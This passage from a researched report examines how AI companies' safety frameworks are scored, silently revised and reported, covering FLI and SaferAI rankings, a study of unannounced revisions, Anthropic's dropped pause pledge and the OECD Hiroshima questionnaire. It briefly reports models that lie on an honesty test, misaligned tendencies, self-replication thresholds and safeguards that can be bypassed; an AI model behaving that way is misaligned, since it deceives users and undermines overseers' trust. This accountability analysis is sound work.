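OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic only in Wang and colleagues' study, and only by one of 30 yes-or-no indicators. Judging one ambiguous promise differently would have produced a tie. The evidence also dates from 2024, and both companies have rewritten their frameworks since.

SaferAI and the institute both rank Anthropic's framework first, but the two rankings aren't fully independent. The institute's reviewers chose the grades, but its frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four categories and draws on evidence SaferAI supplied. If SaferAI's categories omit something important, both schemes probably omit it.

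The two schemes also don't disagree about which company ranks last, because they assessed different sets of companies. SaferAI scored only companies that had published a framework, so it left out Mistral. The institute chose companies mainly for how capable their models were, with at least one from each of three continents, and left out Cohere.

Measuring conduct affects xAI's ranking most clearly. xAI scores higher than the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba in the frameworks domain because it has a framework and they don't. Overall it ranks below both, largely because it failed on current harms, where reviewers criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of minors. How a reader would rank xAI against the two companies therefore depends on whether they care more about written commitments or harm already done.

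Some of the institute's marks have little to do with voluntary commitments. It says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could oppose that policy and still keep every safety promise it has made.

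### How weights can reverse the order

Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, receive marks out of 100 for the wording of their safety frameworks and for the quality of their testing.

| | Wording | Testing | Wording counts for 60% | Wording counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80 | 50 | 68 | 62 |
| Birch | 40 | 80 | 56 | 64 |

When wording counts for 60%, Alder scores 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68, comfortably ahead of Birch. When wording counts for 40%, Birch wins by 2 points. The order changes when wording counts for three sevenths of the total, or about 43%, even though neither company has done anything differently. No calculation can show which weights are right, because that depends on how much someone values a well-written promise compared with a well-run test.

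If Alder had beaten Birch on both measures, the weights wouldn't have mattered. The same comparison can help show which parts of a real ranking to trust. The Future of Life Institute puts Anthropic ahead in five of its six domains and OpenAI ahead in the other, risk assessment, so Anthropic would stay first under most weightings.

The order lower down is more fragile. The institute's main results give only letter grades for each domain, with a number for the overall score, so the effect of removing the current harms domain has to be estimated. If the domain grades use the same cut-offs as the overall grades, xAI would average between 0.64 and 0.78 on the remaining five domains, Z.ai between 0.66 and 0.72, and Alibaba between 0.64 and 0.70. xAI could therefore finish anywhere from fifth to seventh.

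The number of indicators in a domain can also affect how much each one counts. The index has ten indicators for information sharing and four for governance, but the two domains count equally. If the reviewers give equal weight to all the indicators within a domain, each governance indicator counts two and a half times as much as each information-sharing indicator.

SaferAI's peer ceiling also depends on how the four parts of its assessment are weighted. The ceilings for those parts are 75% for governance, 54% for treating risks, 47% for identifying them and 39% for analysing them. Their simple average is 54%, the same as the overall ceiling, so the parts appear to count equally. If governance counted for half the total and the other three parts shared the rest equally, the ceiling would rise to about 61%.

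### Do the scorers agree with one another?

Wang and colleagues reported 76% agreement on their yes-or-no indicators, which is still the clearest check on agreement in these studies. Reviewers have more room to disagree when they must choose a letter grade and decide for themselves how to weigh the evidence.

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely its seven reviewers agreed. An overall grade of C could mean that every reviewer chose C, or that one chose A and another chose F. The institute acknowledges a tension between giving experts discretion and keeping their grades consistent.

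It does describe one disagreement, over how companies treat whistleblowers. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. The lack of reports could mean that employees feel safe raising concerns, or that they are too afraid to speak to anyone outside. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without revealing who gave which.

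For each of their 780 judgements, Stelling and colleagues publish the score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. They list subjective judgement among their limitations, but publishing these details makes the scores easier to challenge. Someone who thinks Cohere deserves more than 8%, for example, can find the criteria they would score differently. A second team could also score the same frameworks without seeing the first team's scores and measure how often the two matched.

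### Do scores reward writing over doing?

The obvious objection to these schemes, which the scorers largely accept, is that a company can raise its score by improving its documents without changing its practices. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does, and that they assess whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. The Future of Life Institute must assume that official reports are truthful, and it doesn't assess how well companies protect their model weights because companies disclose so little about it.

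Critics can also argue that the scores penalise companies for candour. OpenAI was the only company in the index to disclose how its external testing related to its internal use of models, and it admitted that external testers had finished only after staff had been using the models widely. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess risks before broad internal use. That is good advice, but the other companies avoided the same criticism by not disclosing their own timing.

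The scorers can reasonably reply that silence usually loses a company more marks than an admission does. OpenAI still came top for risk assessment, while the institute failed Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral in that domain for offering little to assess. Reviewers also praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. A company that thinks it has lost marks for silence can use the survey to provide more evidence. Overall, the index seems to reward disclosure, even if a particular admission can lower a company's score.

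The institute also tries to assess what companies do, as well as what they write. It grades risk assessment on the tests companies have carried out rather than those they have promised, and current harms on results such as safety benchmarks and reported incidents. This is an advantage over schemes that score only frameworks. But most of the evidence about testing still comes from the companies, so a well-documented weak test may score better than a strong one that outsiders don't know about.

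Those who score only the wording of commitments can reply that wording increasingly matters in itself. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, outsiders have good reason to ask how much it promised. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises so that nobody could prove a violation.

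Alaga and colleagues hope that public grades will start a "race to the top", in which companies improve their frameworks to earn better marks. Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the last two editions of the index, after publishing a more detailed framework and running more evaluations, but this doesn't show that it was responding to its grade. Anthropic received the highest grade for its framework, even though one reviewer thought its retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

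## What happens when a company rewrites its commitments?

A company that writes its own safety framework can avoid breaking it by changing its requirements. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, called the ASL-3 Standard, for some of its models. That same month, it narrowed the standard's security requirements. The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (roughly, elite spies on the staff) from the threats it covered. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic could meet the standard even if a skilled employee could steal a model.

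Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft. It also argued that in the biological attacks that worried it, many people would need access to an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get it through a jailbreak. That may well be right, and Anthropic published the change. But a reviewer who read only the new version would check Anthropic against the narrower standard without learning that it had been wider. The scores in the previous section have the same weakness, since each describes a framework on one date.

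### Measuring silent changes

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that criticised companies over the Seoul deadline, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, on a public page called Watchtower. METR's *Published company policies* links to successive versions of the frameworks so readers can compare them.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) was the first systematic measurement of these rewrites. It examined the frameworks of twelve developers. Seven of them had revised theirs at least once. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and counted an edit as material if it altered what a commitment requires, by changing its scope, its trigger, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company must disclose or what follows from a test result.

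For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. There were three possible answers:

- Announced: the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta disclosed in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
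- Partially announced: the reader would learn only that something in that area had changed. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework, without mentioning that it would now discuss improvements at least every twelve months instead of every six.
- Silent: the reader would learn nothing about it. OpenAI replaced a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and didn't mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

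The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company doesn't identify in its account of the revision. The strict version counts partially announced changes as silent, while the lenient version counts only changes that weren't announced at all. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 revision contained 42 material changes, of which the company announced 18 fully, 14 partially and 10 not at all. Its strict rate is (14 + 10) ÷ 42 = 57%, and its lenient rate is 10 ÷ 42 = 24%.

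| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
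| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. The measure compares a company's account with the text, so the totals exclude xAI's 88 material changes. Counting them as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. Excluding them is a little unfair to the other companies, because xAI explained nothing and so has no rate.

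The rates also depend on how finely one divides a framework. If a company loosens three related commitments and mentions none of them, that counts as three silent changes, though it could reasonably count as one. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### Do commitments get weaker?

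Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. If a change strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, Zhu counted the commitment as weakened. Leaving out these mixed cases only lowers the share to 70%.

The 75% doesn't include the 173 commitments that companies added. If each addition counts as an improvement, the share of changes that weakened something falls to about 48%. But a third of the additions come from a single Meta revision, and some may be trivial. Neither percentage can show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because every change counts the same, whether a company drops a promise to pause development or, like Microsoft, makes its discussions less frequent.

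Companies were also less open about changes that weakened their commitments. On the strict reading, which counts vaguely described changes as silent, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Most of that gap comes from vague descriptions, which companies gave for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which counts only changes left out altogether, the figures were 33% and 30%.

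Zhu doesn't claim that companies did this on purpose. The employees who write a changelog may just be proud of what they added, but the effect on readers is the same.

### How far can the figures be trusted?

*Silent Revision* is a preprint by a single author, Zhu, who relied heavily on language models to code the changes. All of them were Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Zhu wrote the coding rules, reviewed many of the codes individually and settled the disputes, but no other human coded the changes independently.

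The coders had the most trouble deciding what counts as announced. Two further Claude models coded a sample, and each agreed with Zhu's final codes on the three-way choice about 76% of the time. Corrected for chance agreement, that is about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

One of Anthropic's changes was hard to classify as announced or silent. In February 2026 the company removed a commitment to delete model weights in certain circumstances. Its blog post didn't mention the removal, but did say that Anthropic was making its unilateral commitments "more realistic". Zhu first coded the change as partially announced, then as announced because the post had described the general direction, but a stricter coder could easily have called it silent.

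When Zhu reviewed the disputed codes, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so the lenient figure deserves much less confidence. "Between half and two thirds" is probably a safer summary of the strict result than 64%, because the rate by section was lower and the two extra coders found slightly lower rates. The strict result also has no baseline for comparison, because nobody has measured how often companies in other industries silently revise their policies.

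### Numbers that disappeared

Some changes removed a number that outsiders could have used to check the company. Before September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, resulting in progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new version, which Google DeepMind said "sharpened" its definitions, requires the AI to have led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

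Losing the fixed baseline may matter more than losing the "2x", which was only an example. Suppose AI progress ran at a rate of 100 a year from 2020 to 2024, 150 in 2025 and 200 in 2026. The 2026 rate is double the old baseline, but if "historical" means the previous year, it is only a third higher. Google DeepMind also dropped the word "can", so a model that could speed up research but hasn't yet done so no longer seems to meet the definition.

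xAI had a firmer number. In August 2025 it undertook not to deploy a model that lied at least half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI's defence was that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. By the end of June 2026, xAI had replaced the number with a general statement about judging whether risks were acceptable, and it published no explanation. A reader who opened the framework for the first time that summer would have had no reason to suspect that xAI had ever set a limit, let alone that it had released a model on the wrong side of it.

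A company doesn't always change the version number when it changes the text. By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different file, also labeled version 1.1. The original covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, but the replacement covered only those that exceed them. Two people who had each downloaded version 1.1 could therefore disagree about which models it covered.

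### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The best-known revision is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. It now promises to delay only when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors can make strong safety arguments.

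The original pledge had exceptions, and Anthropic had already weakened it. GovAI points to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor heading for catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, required only that a competitor be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Zhu found that in that version Anthropic also replaced its general pledge to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and coded this as a silent change. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it was "maintaining" its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That wasn't false, since the policy still provided for pausing in some cases, but readers could easily have missed how much had changed.

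Anthropic gave several reasons for the 2026 rewrite besides the argument that a lone developer can't control the total risk. It said it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time a trial finished. Anthropic also thought it couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

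The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since finding them could force a costly slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But this is a serious problem for any conditional commitment that lets the company decide whether the condition applies, because the company will be more tempted to avoid finding the danger the more burdensome the promise is to keep.

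Gallagher argues that the episode shows companies abandon voluntary promises once they become burdensome. She cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies when they became inconvenient. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that the rewrite came in the same week that the Pentagon was reportedly threatening Anthropic with penalties unless it gave the military unrestricted access to its models. The timing isn't evidence that the threat caused the rewrite, and Anthropic was reportedly still refusing to allow uses such as mass surveillance of Americans.

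GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first. They thought the pledge had made releasing an unsafe model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a report admitting to high risk wouldn't cause the same outcry as a broken promise. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. They later became more positive, mainly because they thought the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap would make Anthropic more transparent and help make up for the lost pledge. They had also already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Giving up the pledge openly seemed better to them than keeping it and using the exception when the time came, which would have encouraged Anthropic to play down the risk it was adding.

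Anthropic was candid about the main change and much less clear about the rest. Zhu counts over 14,000 words in Anthropic's account of the revision, but the company fully announced only 28 of the 86 material changes. It never mentioned, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic promises in the policy to record the differences between versions in its changelog, but the entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one calling it "a comprehensive rewrite" and one linking to the blog post.

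### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. In the European Union, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, explain in a changelog how and why each update changed the framework, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

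A company could probably meet either requirement without listing every change, because a justification explains why a framework changed, not necessarily what changed in it. Microsoft's full explanation for its new schedule was that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". That may be a good reason, but nobody could work out from it that the interval between updates had doubled. If Microsoft meant its obligations under the EU Code, it had been doing more than the Code requires and used the law as a reason to do less.

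The laws may also not cover a company's most important safety document. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and objects that it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. If SB 53's duty to justify changes applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic had no legal duty to explain why it dropped its pledge to pause, although it did explain.

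In March 2026, Anthropic recorded in the compliance document's changelog that it had revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". When Zhu looked for the earlier texts, Anthropic had withdrawn them from its website, so outsiders could not see what had changed.

There is no sign so far that the duty to justify changes has made companies more open about them. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are far too few to show whether the law had any effect.

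Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Companies could also meet this requirement by publishing a redline, a copy of the document that marks every deletion and insertion. Anthropic is the only company in the study that publishes redlines. It has done so for five of its eight revisions, but not for its February 2026 rewrite.

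A redline shows every change but can be hard to use. Zhu found that the redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, marked all five material changes, but also marked several editorial ones and didn't indicate which changes mattered. Anthropic described the revision as "mostly clarificatory in nature", while Zhu judged that four of the five material changes weakened a commitment. For a complete rewrite, a redline might mark almost every line, and a list of material changes would be far more useful. But a company that wrote its own list would have to decide which changes were material, and would probably be tempted to call some of the weakenings clarifications, so readers need both versions of the text as well as the list.

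A company can also change how it interprets a commitment without editing the text. In February 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity, which under its framework appeared to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. According to Gallagher, OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. A company could settle such questions in advance by publishing its interpretations alongside the framework, as tax authorities do.

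### Learning or backing down?

Companies have a good reason to keep revising their frameworks, since they wrote the first ones when they knew much less about the risks. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first set, didn't justify stronger safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. It said it had set the original threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. If its new assessment was right, keeping the old rule would have meant spending money and effort on the wrong danger. GovAI has reservations about version 3.0, but it also thinks that current frameworks won't stay adequate and is glad that Anthropic keeps revising its own.

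That is a strong argument against freezing the frameworks, but it doesn't justify vague or missing accounts of what changed. A company that has learned something can point to the old rule, the new rule and the evidence that led to the change. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or weakening them. Companies that revise for good reasons therefore have the most reason to publish a full list of changes.

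A company also has more to gain from relaxing a rule just before it would apply to a valuable model than from relaxing it years earlier. It could address this by assessing each model under the framework that was in force when that model's training began, and applying any looser rules only to the next one. It would sometimes have to spend a few months following a rule it no longer believed in, which could be expensive. If Anthropic had done this in May 2025, it could still have decided that its security standard didn't need to cover skilled insiders, but it couldn't have applied that decision to models it was already training.

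## Do shared reporting formats help?

Safety commitments might be easier to check if every company had to answer the same questions. A shared format could make disclosures more complete, because readers notice an unanswered question more easily than a subject a company never brings up. It could also make disclosures comparable, and it might lead companies to behave better because they know they will have to report what they do. A format can achieve one of these without the others. For instance, two companies could answer every question in ways that nobody could compare.

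The evidence so far is strongest that shared formats make reports more complete. The main format for AI companies has done little to make their reports comparable, although a newer format for individual tests shows what comparability would require. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these formats changes what AI developers do, so the best evidence on whether reporting changes conduct comes from laws on carbon reporting.

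### The Hiroshima questionnaire

When the G7 governments issued their code of conduct in 2023, they promised to propose ways of monitoring it. They gave the job to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, which launched a voluntary questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, in February 2025. The questionnaire follows the code's 11 actions and is open to companies that build or use AI.

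In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, written for the American think tank the Brookings Institution, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) assessed the first round of reporting. They counted 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as identifying risks, security, governance and labelling AI-generated content. Most questions in that version took free-text answers, with no page limit.

The OECD encourages companies to update their reports every year. By 30 November 2026, the OECD's website listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. At least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had filed again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere filed for the first time in 2026. The list doesn't include Meta, xAI, Mistral or any Chinese company in either year.

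The number of reports is a poor guide to how much frontier developers disclose. Much of the growth came from France, which went from no reports to ten, while the United States stayed at seven. The organisations on the list include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

Anthropic and OpenAI each published their first report on 15 April 2025 and their second on 2 October 2026, almost 18 months later. The OECD published 31 reports the same day as the second ones and dates Anthropic's to the second quarter, so the delay may not have been the companies' fault. But Anthropic had rewritten its safety framework in the meantime, and anyone relying on the questionnaire would have had only the old answers.

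The OECD posts companies' answers as submitted and doesn't "review, screen, verify, or redact" them. It warns that taking part doesn't certify that a company complies with the code. In a summary of the first round, the OECD (2025) reported that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. Its evidence was what the organisations had written about themselves, though the claim may well be true.

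### Do companies leave less out?

Companies that choose which risks to report leave many out. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 types of AI risk. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged none of them. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they weren't publicly listed, so these figures don't cover all the leading AI developers. Even so, a form with a question about each risk would make such omissions much easier to notice.

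The Hiroshima questionnaire had a mixed effect on completeness. Bogen and colleagues examined 24 first-round reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. About a third linked heavily to other documents, and several organisations marked multiple questions as not applicable. Most organisations didn't clearly separate current practices from planned ones. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether those programmes worked.

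The wording of the questions was part of the problem. Many asked whether a company did something, so companies could answer without explaining how they did it. On privacy, for example, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without describing what the policies did. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and pointed readers to documents they had already published.

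Asking companies more specific questions can lead them to disclose more. The best evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs with researchers elsewhere. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether they disclose specific facts about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The first edition, in 2023, used only public information, and the average score was 37. For the second, in 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit the information themselves.

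The average score rose to 58 in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), and companies disclosed information for an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before. Some companies joined and others left between the two editions, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. But the new disclosures are direct evidence that asking companies precise questions and publishing scores for their answers can make them reveal more.

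The average score then fell 18 points to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published that December. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers conclude that transparency has declined, but they also added new indicators and companies, so at least some of the drop may reflect harder criteria and a different group of companies.

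The scoring is strict. In the 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. OpenAI had written that its data included public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and trainers. Presumably this was too vague, because a list that starts with "including" leaves room for any other source. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point for a narrower disclosure, the name of its web crawler and how website owners can opt out.

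A high score on the index shows that a company is open, but not that it is careful. IBM scored far above every other company, yet METR doesn't count it among the companies that have published a framework for severe risks.

The European Union's format comes closest to requiring completeness. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model the chapter covers and give it to the EU's AI Office before releasing the model in Europe. The report must describe the model, the risks the developer identified, how it tested for them and what safeguards it chose. The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and when that reasoning would no longer hold.

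That last requirement is unusually useful. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it can't carry out a cyberattack without expert help. If the developer also writes that this argument would fail once the model could plan an attack by itself, the AI Office knows to look for that ability when the model is upgraded. A system card might contain the same explanation, but the developer decides whether to include it.

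Companies may still interpret the headings differently. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is meant to help by showing what a developer might write, with sections on what a model report should contain and when to update it. The general public benefits less than the AI Office because, under the code, developers need to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Most outsiders might never see the nearly complete record that the code could produce.

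### Can readers compare the answers?

OpenAI and Anthropic published their first Hiroshima reports, both titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), on the same day. The table shows their answers to the opening question, about how a company defines or classifies AI risks. The last row shows their answers to a yes-or-no question later in the same section.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
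|---|---|---|
| How it classifies risks | By capability level (High or Critical), and by likelihood and impact into acceptable, needing mitigation or unacceptable | Refers readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its own website |
| Kinds of risk it lists | Eight, including threats to public safety, loss of privacy and bias | None in the answer itself |
| Does it use incident reports to help identify risks? | Yes | Yes |

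Only the last row allows a direct comparison, and it reveals very little. Both companies could truthfully answer yes even if one studied every incident its competitors report and the other read a summary once a year. On the first question, readers learn something about OpenAI but need another source for Anthropic.

Anthropic had a sensible reason to use links, since one page can serve several sets of commitments and stay up to date. For example, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page marks which pledges each of its practices relates to. But Anthropic can edit its website at any time, so a reader who follows a link from the 2025 report may find what the company does now instead of what it did in 2025, and may not be able to tell the difference. This resembles the problem of silent revisions, except that the company can change its answer without editing the report.

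The reports also differed in focus. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 organisations described company-wide practices, 10 mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of it. If one company describes its general policy on red-teaming and another describes the tests it ran on a single model, a reader can't tell which company tests more.

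The second version of the questionnaire fixes some of this. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* asks each respondent whether it builds models, develops applications or uses AI, and adds checklists alongside the open questions. Bogen and colleagues had recommended similar changes in January 2026. A researcher could now count how many model developers use outside red-teamers without interpreting 35 written responses.

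Several of the new questions cover promises that outsiders have struggled to check. They include whether a company restricts access to important AI assets to those who need it, and whether it monitors for suspicious activity by insiders. Both practices were part of the White House commitment on model weights, for which most signatories had published no evidence. A ticked box would still be only the company's word, but it would be a clear claim that a later investigation could disprove.

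Checkboxes can also make companies look more alike than they are. One box is for companies that require enhanced safety measures once a model reaches a threshold for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic could both tick it, although their thresholds for biological weapons differ in what the model must be able to do and in what happens next. Companies explain how they define thresholds for severe risk under a separate question, whose notes mention the Seoul commitments. A useful comparison would have to rely on those answers, which are still free text. Companies without formal thresholds can describe how they make decisions instead.

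The OECD designed the new version to attract a wider range of organisations, and will use reports it received by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis. IT-Online quotes the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, as expecting the simpler process to help small and medium-sized firms especially. Broad participation is a reasonable goal for a general questionnaire, but it conflicts with the needs of someone checking frontier developers, because a form that suits both a school and OpenAI can't include many detailed questions about biological weapons.

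### What two test scores need to have in common

Reports on a single model can be much more detailed. System cards often include test scores, and a percentage seems easy to compare. But suppose two developers give their models the same 100 questions about why a biology experiment failed and publish these results:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% | 40% |
| Attempts per question | Five; any correct answer counts | One |
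| Prompt | Asks for step-by-step reasoning and includes worked examples | The question alone |
| Tools | Web search | None |
| Human baseline | Biology students, 30% | Specialists, 70% |

B's model could be more capable than A's despite its lower score, because A's model had five attempts at each question and B's had one. Assume for simplicity that every question is equally hard for a given model and that each attempt is independent. If A's model has a chance *p* of answering correctly on one attempt, its chance of getting at least one of five attempts right is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. That equals 60% when *p* is about 17%, compared with 40% for B's model. With five attempts, B's model would score 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

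Real questions vary in difficulty, which would reduce the effect of extra attempts. But A's model also had a better prompt and a search engine, so its score under B's conditions might be lower than 17%. Neither developer has done anything wrong, since five attempts might suit a threat where the attacker can try each answer in a laboratory, and one attempt might suit a threat where the first mistake would ruin the plan.

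The human baselines can also mislead. Developer A can report that its model scored twice as high as people did, while developer B reports that its model scored well below them. These results mostly reflect whom each developer recruited, though they make A's model sound dangerous and B's sound safe. The baselines would also depend on whether the people could search the web and how long they had.

The developers would also need to test comparable versions of their models. If B had tested the version it sells to the public, which refuses some dangerous questions, a wrong answer and a refusal might both count as failures. The score would then depend on both the model's ability to answer and its safeguards, and someone who bypassed the safeguards could get far more help from the model than the score suggested.

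*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A report that follows the standard explains how the test relates to a real threat, how the developer built and graded it, which version of the model it tested and how it tried to bring out the model's full ability. The report also gives the results with their uncertainty, describes any human baseline and explains what the developer concluded. The paper includes a three-page template.

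STREAM covers how to report a test, not which test to run, so it would let readers see that A's and B's scores aren't comparable but wouldn't make them comparable. Detailed reports could sometimes also replace estimates with reported figures. If A published its average score per attempt as well as its best of five, nobody would need to estimate the 17%. But a proper comparison would still require running both models under the same conditions.

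*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends that countries coordinate their model evaluations to produce comparable evidence. The project had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, which suggests some interest in common methods in China too. None of those companies has answered the Hiroshima questionnaire.

### Does reporting change what companies do?

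The evidence from AI companies consists mostly of what participants say about themselves. According to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, companies noticed several internal benefits from answering the Hiroshima questions. Bogen and colleagues think the process can help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what and find gaps in its policies. These benefits are plausible, since an employee asked to record who can stop a release may discover that nobody has that authority. But the companies volunteered to take part, and nobody has compared them with similar companies that didn't.

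Researchers have measured how mandatory reporting affects carbon emissions. In 2013 the United Kingdom began requiring publicly listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared affected British companies with other European companies before and after the change. Saeri and colleagues cite the paper's main result, that the British companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to their European peers.

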